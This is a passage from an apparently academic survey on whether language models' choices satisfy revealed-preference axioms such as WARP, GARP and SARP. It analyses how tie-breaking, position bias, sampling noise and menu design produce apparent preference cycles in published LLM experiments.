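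A tie-breaking rule that picks different members of the same tied set on different menus can violate WARP even if it involves no chance. Suppose a, b and c are tied, and the chooser always picks the second option in alphabetical order. In pairs, it picks b over a, c over a and c over b, which fits the ranking c ≻ b ≻ a. But when the menu is a, b and c, it picks b, whereas a chooser with that ranking would pick c. A language model that favoured the label "B" whenever options were tied would violate WARP in this way.

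Some tie-breaking rules depend on earlier answers. Suppose a chooser picks whichever tied option they have picked less often, and goes by alphabetical order when the counts are equal. Asked about a and b, then b and c, then c and a, they pick a, then b, then c. These picks form a cycle even though the chooser values all three options equally. A language model could follow such a rule only if its earlier answers were still in the conversation.

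Pokharel and colleagues point out that a tie-breaking method can be consistent within each run but give different results across runs. In their example, the method draws a random ranking at the start of each run and answers every question from it, so a tied chooser would never produce a cycle within a run. But if a researcher took the answer about each pair from a different run, the answers would be independent coin flips and the one-in-four rate would return. They also describe the opposite case, a method that produces the same cycles every time. "Pick the first" does this when the pairs always appear in the same rotating order, so a cycle that returns on every repetition doesn't prove a cyclic preference.

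### Near-ties and majority votes

Two options rarely have exactly the same value, but a small difference may not matter much if choices are noisy. The standard model of noisy choice adds a random amount to each option's utility and picks the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's sampling rule has exactly this form at the level of tokens, with the logits as the utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise. The noise follows a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. For two options, the model reduces to logistic choice:

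P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Here Δ is the utility of x minus the utility of y, measured in units of the noise. In these calculations, each utility depends only on the option, although real logits also depend on labels and positions.

Suppose that a is better than b by some gap, and b is better than c by the same gap. Let p be the chance that the chooser picks the better of two neighbours, and q the chance that they pick a over c. If the answers are independent, Pokharel and colleagues show that

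P(cycle) = p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)²q

The first term is the chance of the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, in which only the last answer is wrong. The second is the chance of the reverse cycle, in which two answers are wrong. With a gap of 0.1, p is 52.5% and q is 55.0%, so the total chance of a cycle is 24.8%, almost the same as for exact ties. With a gap of 2, p rises to 88.1% and q to 98.2%, and the total falls to 2.8%.

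Under logistic noise, the chance of a cycle is at most 25%, whatever the three utilities are. The odds of the three choices around a cycle multiply to 1, so the two directions of the cycle are equally likely. In the product of their probabilities, each pair contributes the chance of one answer times the chance of the other, which is at most 1/4. The product is therefore at most 1/64, so each direction has a chance of at most 1/8, and the two together at most 1/4. A cycle rate clearly above 25%, over many triples with independent answers, must have another cause, such as a real cyclic preference or a position habit combined with rotating lists.

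Researchers often ask the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer. This doesn't help when a model settles exact ties by coin flip, because the majority of any odd number of fair flips is itself a fair flip. With three tied options, the votes on the three pairs form a cycle one time in four, just as single answers do. In a near-tie, the better option has a small advantage in every sample, and the vote amplifies it.

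| Samples per pair | Exact tie | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24.8% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| 11 | 25% | 23.7% | 6.9% | below 0.01% |
| 101 | 25% | 15.5% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 1,001 | 25% | 0.4% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Even with 101 samples per pair, about one in six records contains a cycle when the gap is 0.1. With an even number of samples, the vote may be tied, so the researcher needs their own tie-breaking rule. Twenty coin flips split ten to ten only 17.6% of the time, so a vote over 20 samples usually picks a winner even when the two options are exactly tied.

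Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. If the noise shrinks to a twentieth, a gap of 0.1 acts like a gap of 2, and the chance of a cycle falls from 24.8% to 2.8%. An exact tie remains a tie at any temperature above zero. Neither remedy helps if the chooser breaks ties by a fixed position rule, because every sample with the options in the same order then gives the same answer.

#### Cycles in longer lists

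Under logistic noise, cycles come mostly from options that are close in value. Pokharel and colleagues prove that as a list of equally spaced options gets longer, the share of triples that are cyclic falls roughly as one over the square of its length. This is because most triples in a long list contain options that are far apart, and the chooser hardly ever gets those wrong. If the chooser instead picks the better option with the same probability p on every pair, results from Chatterjee and Bhattacharya imply that a share p(1 − p) of all triples is cyclic. A 10% error rate would make 9% of triples cyclic, even in a list without any close options.

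Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open language models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models compared pairs of households in need of housing, or pairs of emergency patients, and decided which should come first. The share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the researchers included more households or patients. They concluded that the noise in the language models' choices does not depend on distance in rank in the way the logistic model requires.

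The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers formed the shorter lists by sampling at random from the full one, and a random sample has on average the same share of cyclic triples as the full list, whatever produced the cycles. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's formula for the expected number of cycles also gives a constant share for options drawn from any fixed population, including one with logistic noise. New options from such a population fill the spaces between existing ones, whereas in the equally spaced model they extend the list at its ends. A constant share is therefore compatible with logistic choice among options that include many near-ties.

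### Could anyone exploit the cycle?

Philosophers and economists often explain what is wrong with cyclic preferences by describing a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with what they started with but less money. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and prefers C to A. The professor starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 for each swap, first A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The professor now has contract A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

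The pump works because the professor *strictly* prefers each new contract, and anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay at least a small amount to get it. A chooser who values A, B and C equally would not pay $20, or even one cent, to swap A for C, because C minus the fee is worse than C, and C is exactly as good as A. If the swaps were free, the chooser might go round the cycle many times but would lose nothing.

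A cycle in the forced-choice record therefore doesn't show that the chooser can be exploited. Suppose coin flips between tied options made the chooser pick A over B, B over C and C over A. A trader who read these choices as strict preferences would offer to replace the chooser's A with C for a small fee, and the chooser would refuse because it values the two equally. The forced choices don't involve a fee, so they can't distinguish a chooser who would pay one from a chooser who wouldn't.

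#### Foresight and other objections

The simple pump can fail even against someone with strict cyclic preferences. If the professor knows in advance that the dean will offer exactly three trades, they can reason backwards from the last one, which they would accept, ending up with A minus the fees. They prefer C to that, so they should stop after the first trade and keep C.

*Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a different set of offers, in which the payment comes first. The professor can pay at once to keep A. If they refuse, they can take B. If they refuse that too, they can choose between C and A. At the last step they would choose C over A, so at the second step they would choose B over C. The first choice is therefore between paying for A and ending up with B, and they prefer to pay if the fee is small enough. Yet they could have had A for free by refusing the first two offers and choosing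 A at the end. Someone who is indifferent between A, B and C also has no reason to pay, because whatever they get by refusing the first offer is as good as A and comes without a fee.

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money-pump argument applies only to cycles of strict preference, so other failures of transitivity need a different argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. They are indifferent within the first two pairs but not the third, so no utility function fits their preferences.

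If coin flips settle the two indifferent pairs, this coffee drinker's choices form a cycle one time in four, as often as those of someone who values all three cups equally. But if any difference in price, however small, breaks an indifference, small charges can turn the drinker's preferences into a strict cycle that a trader can exploit. Suppose the cup with three lumps costs a little extra, the cup with two costs a smaller amount extra, and the cup with one costs nothing extra. The drinker would choose three lumps over one despite the higher price, two over three because two is cheaper, and one over two for the same reason.

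Incomparability creates a different risk. Suppose someone has no preference between jobs in two cities but does not value them equally, and a small pay cut in either job would not create a preference. They might swap the first job for the second, then swap back to the first at lower pay. Neither swap goes against their preferences, yet they end up worse off than when they started. If they valued the jobs equally, the pay cut would lead them to refuse the second swap. A trader offering these two swaps can't be sure of a profit, since the person may keep the second job. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a longer sequence of offers that guarantees a profit if the person always avoids the risk of ending up with something worse than they could have had.

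#### Noise and position habits

The guarantee that a tied chooser refuses to pay also depends on noise-free choices. Under logistic noise, someone who values A and B equally would sometimes accidentally pay to swap them. If the fee lowers utility by 0.1 in units of the noise, they accept 47.5% of the time. If it lowers utility by 1, they accept 27% of the time, so the trader collects 0.27 per offer on average. No fee earns more than about 0.28 per offer, and this maximum shrinks in proportion to the noise. The trader can keep offering to swap the same two options, so no cycle is needed.

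A trader can exploit a strong position habit more reliably. Suppose being first in the list sways the chooser as much as $5 would. When the chooser holds A, the trader can list "B for a fee of $1" first and "keep A" second. The chooser accepts because being first outweighs the fee. The trader then offers C for B and A for C in the same way, so the chooser ends up with A again and $3 less. If position mattered only when options were exactly tied, the fee would break the tie and the chooser would refuse the first offer.

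How much a trader could gain therefore depends on how large a difference in value the habit can override. Buchanan and Foster found that the way they presented investment options visibly changed the models' choices only when the options were close in value. This would limit a trader to small fees, though an automated trader could charge them many times. The trader also has to control the order of the list. If "keep A" came first, the habit in the $5 example would make the chooser turn down even a free swap to something worth $4 more.

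## How do language models choose between options of equal value?

Whether ties lead to contradictions depends on how the chooser breaks them. Language models mostly choose by position in the list and rarely choose at random with equal probability. The position they favour can change with the wording of the question and the options offered.

### The same option twice

A researcher can create an exact tie by offering a model the same option twice. Buchanan and Foster did this with twelve models that chose between investment portfolios. Each description gave only an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. For each of 170 portfolios, they wrote a placebo menu that listed it as both option A and option B, so only the label and position differed. The models ran at temperature 1 and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

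Buchanan and Foster summarise the answers with a reflexivity index:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

A model that splits its answers evenly between the two letters has an index, R, of 1, and a model that always names the same letter has an index of 0. The favoured letter's average share of the answers is 1 − R/2, so a model with an index of 0.1 names the favoured letter 95% of the time on average. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

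| Model | Reflexivity | Share of favoured letter | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 58% | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 60% | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 87% | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 96% | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 96% | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 99% | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.301 |
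| GPT-4o Mini | 0.008 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 100% | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 100% | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 100% | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Sampling error can't explain the low scores. Buchanan and Foster collected only 20 answers per menu from the Claude and GPT models, but a model that chose perfectly evenly would still average about 0.82 on samples of that size, far above 0.072. The scores for the seven models with public weights came directly from the logits, so sampling didn't affect them.

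The index doesn't show which letter a model favoured, or whether it favoured the same letter on every menu. A model that always named A for safe portfolios and B for risky ones would also score 0. Six of the seven models with public weights leaned towards the first option, and Gemma 4 leaned towards the second. These leanings were unstable. Qwen 3 (8B) favoured the first option by an average of 0.30 logits on one set of menus, but favoured the second by 0.97 on randomly drawn menus. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact table, Ministral 3's reflexivity index rose from 0.09 to 0.72. A more neutrally worded sentence lowered Gemma 2's from 0.80 to 0.17.

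This instability can affect a revealed-preference test even when every menu lists its options alphabetically. A model that always chooses the first option will look consistent on such menus, but a model that chooses the first option on some and the second on others can produce a cycle.

The tie-breaking rule can also change while the estimated utility function stays the same. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to be almost neutral towards risk. The training for one copy also penalised unequal probabilities for identical portfolios. Both copies had an estimated risk aversion of about 0.0001, but the reflexivity index was 0.606 without the penalty and 0.994 with it.

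### Asking for a random choice

Language models can favor some options over others of equal value even when asked to choose at random. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random from 200 sets of options that the researchers considered equivalent. They repeated each question 50 times at temperature 1 and allowed no reasoning. Their randomness index is 1 when a model spreads its answers evenly and 0 when it always gives the same one. On English text questions, the index ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's score fell to 0.18 when the questions were in Chinese.

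Some of the sets involved brands or textures, so a model may have preferred some options to others. Even so, it didn't follow an instruction to ignore any such preference. Researchers who want a model to choose randomly between tied options can't rely on the prompt.

In the one comparison that Buchanan and Foster ran, asking four small models to explain their reasoning before answering increased the average effect of position in all four. In Llama 3.1 (8B), the first option's advantage rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits, and Qwen 3 (8B) switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. The models also responded more strongly to differences in return when they reasoned, but the effect of position grew faster.

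### Options that are close but different

Results in Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradict their main text's conclusion that position bias has no economic consequence. They based that conclusion on the bias appearing only when the portfolios are identical, in which case the investor gets the same thing whichever letter the model names. For the appendix, they showed each pair in both orders to the seven models with public weights and counted the order-decided pairs, in which the model named the same position both times and so chose a different option each time.

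| Type of pair | Average difference in value, in logits | Order-decided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 6.1 | 0 of 1,260 |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal utility according to the fitted formula | 1.8 | 42% |

The pattern follows from adding the effects of value and position. Suppose being listed first adds 2 logits to an option's score. If the better option leads by 6 logits on value, it wins in either position. If it leads by 1, it wins when listed first and loses when listed second. Position therefore decides the choice exactly when its effect is larger than the difference in value.

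The pairs in the last row were tied only according to a utility formula that Buchanan and Foster had fitted to each model. After the researchers removed the effect of position, the models' scores for the two options still differed by 1.8 logits on average. If the ties had been exact, even the smallest advantage for one position would have decided every pair.

For Llama 3.1 (70B), listing an option first had about the same effect as raising its expected return by 3.6 percentage points, with the risk term held fixed. The first position added 0.59 logits on average, and each percentage point of expected return added 0.16.

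#### Evidence from choices between texts

Position also affects choices that don't involve money. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models prefer descriptions of products, papers and films written by a language model to those written by people, which they called "AI-AI bias". *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed their data. In the 27 runs that recorded how often the model chose the first text, the order of the texts decided the choice on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

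Some of this may be chance rather than position bias. Most of these runs had one answer for each order, and a model that flipped a fair coin would name the same position twice half the time. The share of answers that went to the first text is better evidence, because coin flips would keep it near 50%. It was 92% when Llama 3.1 (70B) judged product descriptions by another model, Mixtral, and 11% when GPT-3.5 judged film summaries by GPT-4. GPT-3.5's preference for the second text wasn't stable, though, as two runs of the same comparison on the same day gave 11% and 49%.

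*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested models that judge which of two responses is better, showing each pair in both orders. The judges chose whichever response was shown first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever was shown second both times in 4.2%. Random choices would have made these two figures about equal, so the difference suggests a real lean towards the first position. Some researchers go further and treat a model as indifferent between two options when its choice depends on their order.

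Changing the labels doesn't remove position bias. In an experiment reported in *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing between images still picked the first one 52% of the time after the researchers replaced the letter labels with arbitrary two-character codes. An even spread would have given 28%. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of labels and position separately in Gemma 4 (12B) and Qwen3-8B. Giving the options new letters without moving them changed 9% of Gemma's answers and 14% of Qwen's. Moving the options while keeping their letters changed 12% of Gemma's answers and 23% of Qwen's.

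### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, a model names the letter with the highest score, however small its lead. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest to an even split on the placebo menus, with 58% for the favoured letter at temperature 1. On a single menu, that split corresponds to a lead of about 0.33 logits. At temperature 0.1, the same lead would raise the favoured letter's share to 96%, and the reflexivity index would fall from 0.84 to 0.07. At temperature zero, the model would always name the favoured letter, so its choices would look as one-sided as those of every other model in the study.

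Repeating a question at temperature zero can't reveal a tie, because the model runs the same calculation each time. A hundred identical answers therefore count as one observation. A researcher who treated them as independent would mistake a tie for a strong preference.

The variation often reappears when the researcher changes the wording. Suppose options A and B are nearly tied, and one wording gives A a lead of 0.2 logits while another gives B the same lead. At temperature 1, two answers to the same wording disagree about half the time. At temperature 0, they never disagree, but the two wordings always give opposite answers. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this mechanism to explain the results of asking Qwen3.6-27B to judge 40 pairs of responses with 48 wordings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls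 would disagree from 35% to 0.6%, but the part of the variation that came from the wording rose almost fivefold.

A model's answer at temperature zero can still change occasionally. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, notes that the same prompt can produce different tokens depending on how many other prompts the computer is processing in the same batch. The cause is tiny rounding differences, which matter only when the leading tokens have similar scores (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that such near-ties are rare, with the top two tokens within 0.1 logits of each other at about 1% of positions in the generated text and within 0.001 at about one in 10,000.

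An answer that flips at temperature zero is therefore a sign that the two options have nearly equal scores, but the options may still differ in value. For example, if being listed first adds 2 logits to an option's score, the scores are equal when the second option's value is 2 logits higher.

### Why the transitivity scores are so high

Most of the models in Buchanan and Foster's study have a transitivity index above 0.95, even though position settles many close choices. This is partly because of how Buchanan and Foster calculate the index. They first combine the scores from both orders to cancel the effect of position. They then count a set of three portfolios only if the first two comparisons point in the same direction, for example a over b and b over c. The index is the share of these sets in which the model also ranks a over c.

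This rule doesn't exclude any cycles, because every cycle meets the condition. But it excludes the whole set if one of the first two comparisons is an exact tie, and the position correction turns any comparison that position alone decided into an exact tie. In a near-tie, the small difference in value that remains after the correction determines the direction, even if position would have decided the model's actual answer. The index therefore measures whether the corrected scores form a ranking, not how often the model's answers would form a cycle if a researcher asked each question once, in one order.

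The scores are still informative. If the corrected differences were pure noise, half of the sets that count would be cycles and the index would be about 0.5, but all twelve models scored much higher. Qwen 3 (8B) had an index of 0.957, and its few cycles can't be sampling errors because they came from logits. Claude 4.5 Haiku's lower score of 0.857 is harder to interpret because Buchanan and Foster estimated each of its comparisons from 25 answers per menu, and a sample that small can easily get the direction of a near-tie wrong.

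#### Adding a third option

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than the other two. The models had no reason to choose it, and its presence shouldn't have changed the odds between the first two. Buchanan and Foster measured this with an independence index, which is 1 when the odds stay the same. The index ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.122 for Gemma 4. On a single menu, an index of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

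A change of that size has no visible effect when one option leads by 1,000 to 1, because it still leads by at least 67 to 1. If the odds are 2 to 1, the same change can reverse the choice. The model then chooses x from a menu of x and y but chooses y when z is added, which violates WARP. Buchanan and Foster likewise conclude that the models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not.

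Their results for the twelve models give little support to their suggestion that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to a third option are closely related, since the correlation between the two indices is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 split identical portfolios fairly evenly, but the third option shifted its odds a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the opposite pattern.

### Ties stated in the prompt

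A model might break its own ties by position and still recognise a tie when someone describes one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of 50 items, some of them explicitly tied. They then asked about the person's top k items, choosing k so that only some members of a tied group could be included. If the ranking is a ≻ b ∼ c ∼ d ≻ e, for instance, the top two items are a and any one of b, c and d, so the ranking doesn't determine whether b is in the top two.

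| Model | Answered "uncertain" when allowed | Listed the whole tied group | Answered "yes" when only yes or no was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 60% | 90% |

The first column shows how often the models recognised that the question about a tied item had no definite answer. For the second column, Hosseini and colleagues asked only for a list of the top k items. A model could return the whole tied group, which made the list longer than k, or cut the group to fit, as Gemini always did. For the last column, the model had to list the top k items and then say whether a particular tied item belonged in the top k.

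These forced answers can't all be right. If a model answers yes for b, c and d, it has put four items in the top two. Each answer looks definite on its own, and the contradiction appears only when a researcher combines the answers. GPT-5.2 reported the uncertainty in most cases when it had that option, but the forced format hid nearly all of it.

Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models problems that required breaking ties to reach a solution. In one of these, each person owns a house and ranks all the houses, with ties. The task is to reassign the houses so that no group could trade among themselves and make someone better off without making anyone in the group worse off. With ten people, GPT-5.2 solved 53 of 60 problems that had a solution, often by choosing a tied house that allowed a longer chain of swaps. With thirty people, half of its answers matched those of a procedure that always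 takes the first tied house on the list, and all of these matching answers were wrong. A model that can break ties purposefully in small problems may fall back on list order in larger ones.

Some defaults depend on content instead of position. For example, knowing only how someone ranks four items doesn't tell us whether they would prefer the first and fourth together or the second and third. When a ranking didn't determine which of two bundles a person would prefer, the four models usually chose the bundle with the single best item, although they could answer "can't decide". This is missing information, not a tie, but a fixed rule like this would look like a genuine preference in a test of a model's own choices. Hosseini and colleagues could set the temperature for two of the models, and lowering it to zero didn't change this pattern.

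### Sorting the options first

If a program sorts the options alphabetically before every question, the model sees the same prompt however the options arrived, so their original order can't change its answer. Teng and colleagues tested this on tasks such as matching a customer's message to the right request. Without sorting or extra training, shuffling the options once changed 12% of Gemma's answers and 20% of Qwen's.

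But the trained models' answers still depend on the position of the options. When Teng and colleagues sorted the options from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2% and 8.5% of the models' answers changed, with no change in accuracy. They conclude that sorting "only freezes an arbitrary convention".

When a model breaks ties by a fixed rule, the rule can look like a preference. Suppose a model values a bus and a car equally and always names the first option listed. If the options are in alphabetical order, the model will seem to prefer the bus. Writing "automobile" instead of "car" would reverse the apparent preference.

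Sorting doesn't prevent contradictions between menus of different sizes either, because a new option can push the existing ones into different positions. When Teng and colleagues added an irrelevant option to sorted lists, 3.1% and 2.2% of the answers switched from one of the original options to another. These tasks had correct answers, so the figures don't measure how often answers would switch between tied options.

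Their own system, Prism-1, scores each option separately, without letting the model see the others, so two identical descriptions must get identical scores. Ties are visible in the scores, but a program that has to return a single option still needs a rule for breaking them.

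## Do language models pass the test on menus and budgets?

Language models can score close to perfect when they divide a budget, but they do worse when they pick from a list. In the one test that asked for dollar amounts, all six models failed. Ties could explain many of the failures on short lists, but not the large failures on budgets or the failures on dollar amounts, because those tests allow for ties.

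### Dividing a budget

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (November 2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods. Each run had 25 rounds with randomly drawn prices, and they made 100 runs in each of four domains at temperature zero. They checked every run against GARP and calculated Afriat's index, which is 1 when the choices waste none of the budget. In separate variations, they reworded the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" and replaced the free division of points with a menu of 11 options.

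| Goods | Runs that satisfied GARP | Average index | Index with reworded prices | Index with 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today, money in a month | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself, money for a stranger | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat, tomatoes | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People who did the original tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985, so GPT-3.5 was more consistent than they were. Its few failures were also small. The 19 runs that failed in the third domain must have averaged about 0.98 for the overall average to be 0.997. GARP allows ties between divisible goods, so an exact tie can't explain these failures, but a near-tie might. Divisions close to the best one are almost as good, so a small arithmetic error is enough to violate GARP.

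The failures with 11 options are much larger. A coarse menu can make a consistent chooser violate GARP, because its favorite division may not be on the menu, but the size of these violations is limited. Suppose the options run from 0 to 100 points on the first good in steps of 10. Any bundle that costs 90 points or less leaves at least 10 to spare, so some option on the menu contains at least as much of both goods and more of one. If the chooser prefers more of each good, it must prefer the option it took to that bundle. Ignoring bundles that cost more than 90 points therefore removes every cycle, so a consistent chooser scores at least 0.9, however it breaks ties.

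Between 32% and 55% of GPT-3.5's runs with 11 options scored below 0.9, depending on the domain. If the options were evenly spaced, neither ties nor the coarse menu can explain those runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model tended to pick the first or last option when the format was unfamiliar. Those options are the most extreme bundles on the menu, so picking them out of habit can lower the score a lot. Suppose 100 points buy 50 units of A or 100 of B in one round, and 100 of A or 50 of B in the next. A model that takes all A and then all B buys the more expensive good both times and scores 0.5.

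They also suggest that the reworded prices made the model default to the midpoint. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always spent 50 points on each good would satisfy GARP perfectly. In the third domain, GPT-3.5 tended to buy relatively more of a good when its price rose, perhaps because it sometimes read the prices the wrong way round.

#### Later models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the domains in July 2025 with four later models. Its menu had 21 options in steps of 5 points, so by the same argument a consistent chooser would score at least 0.95. Each cell in the table gives the figure for risky assets first, then the figure for sharing money.

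| Model | Free division | 21 options | All 25 rounds in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 1.000, 0.996 | 0.999, 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 0.994 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.853, 0.936 | 0.841, 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.902, 0.916 | 0.739, 0.889 |

The two large models no longer had trouble with the menu. The small models averaged below 0.95 in both domains, so ties can't explain their results either. Each conversation in the free-division runs included the model's earlier answers, so a model could stay consistent by continuing a pattern it had already started. It might do worse if every round began a new conversation.

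The evidence on assigned roles conflicts. Wang and colleagues found that giving the models a gender, age or occupation had no significant effect on their scores. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made violations of GARP substantially more common. Andrews also points out that a test with two goods and a limited number of budgets is fairly easy, and that richer problems might expose more failures.

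*Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) tested whether models' choices between gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity and two other axioms of expected utility. According to Andrews, it found widespread violations, but models that wrote out more reasoning complied far better. In the small models that Buchanan and Foster tested, reasoning strengthened the effect of position, so a model that complies better overall doesn't necessarily break ties more evenly.

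### Would random choices pass too?

A pass means little if someone choosing at random would often pass too. Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend one day and £20 the next, at the same prices, and spends all of it both times. The second bundle was too expensive on the first day, so the two purchases can't contradict each other. Any shopper would pass this test, even one choosing at random. A contradiction is possible only if the budgets cross, so that each day's purchase could have been affordable on the other day.

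Researchers therefore simulate random choosers on the same budgets. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, 99.9% of the random choosers violated GARP, so a pass rate of 81% or more is strong evidence that the model's choices were not random. It is weaker evidence of a preference, since a model that always split the points equally would also pass.

#### Moral questions from 100 options

Random choosers matter even more in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025), which tested 39 models in October 2024. The models rated, from 0 to 5, their agreement with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In the first round, they could give any ratings on this scale. In each of the next 160 rounds, they had to choose from a menu of 100 options, each a complete set of five ratings.

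Each menu worked like a budget. A round started from an extreme set of ratings, such as 0 for every statement, and each step away from those ratings had a price. The price was 2 per step for one statement and 1 per step for the others, and every option on the menu had a total price of exactly 12. Combining 32 starting points with five sets of prices gave 160 rounds.

No model satisfied GARP, and the highest index was only 0.417. Seror warns against reading these scores as direct measures of consistency. The 100 options were a random sample of those that fitted the budget, so the option a consistent model would have chosen might be missing. The test therefore compares each model with 1,000 simulated records of random choices from the same menus. A model passes at the 5% level if at most 5% of the random records score at least as high as it does.

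| Model | Index | Random records that scored as high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 0.417 | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.400 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 0.400 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.333 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 0.231 | 88.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.200 | 96.6% |

Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed, and the chance of seven or more passing would have been below 1%. Some of the models were therefore probably not choosing at random, but it is hard to know which. None of the seven would pass at about 0.13%, the threshold corrected for 39 tests. One of the seven was the tiny Llama 3.2 (1B), while the much larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (405B) failed. Five models scored lower than 95% of their random records, which is also more than expected by chance.

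A model that fails this test may have inconsistent preferences or may be indifferent between the options, and the test can't distinguish the two. Seror treats random choice as irrational, but a model that valued all 100 options equally could also choose at random. One Mistral model added a note that its answer was "just a random selection". Several models chose "Option 1" in every round, which amounts to random choice because new options were drawn each time. The test can still detect a preference strong enough to stand out from random variation in a model's choices.

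Seror also estimated an ideal rating for each statement from the choices of the seven models that passed. The estimates all fell between 2.2 and 3.1, close to the middle of the scale, and Seror interprets them as neutral moral positions. Random choices would also tend to produce estimates near the middle, because the starting points covered every extreme. Llama 3.2 (1B) had rated all five statements 0 in the unrestricted round, yet its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8.

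### Choosing an action at work

A shorter menu makes ties easier to study. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, an undated benchmark from the software project PrefGraph, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on five kinds of workplace decision. In each case, the model read a description, such as a job application, and chose from menus of two or three actions. The menus covered all ten pairs of the five possible actions and five of the trios. Each kind of decision had 50 cases, one for each combination of ten descriptions and five styles of instruction.

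| Decision | Cases that satisfied SARP | Clear-cut cases that did | Choices reversed by a third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | 92% | 93% | 2 |
| Customer support | 88% | 87% | 3 |
| Procurement | 84% | 93% | 8 |
| Content moderation | 82% | 60% | 9 |
| Job applications | 74% | 87% | 15 |

These results come from models run at temperature zero. Random choices would pass only about one time in 2,000, because the 15 menus allow 2¹⁰ × 3⁵ = 248,832 possible records of choices and only 120 of them match a ranking of the five actions.

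A tie can easily cause a failure, though, because SARP treats every choice as a strict preference. When "hold the application" and "arrange a phone screen" are equally good, the model fails if it picks one when offered only those two and the other when a third option is added.

Something similar happened in one of PrefGraph's examples. GPT-4o-mini chose the phone screen over holding the application, but switched to holding it when the menu also included automatic rejection. PrefGraph describes this as a compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes the middle one more likely to be chosen. But if the menus listed the actions from harshest to most favourable, the model chose the second option both times. A model that picks the second option when two actions tie would show the same reversal.

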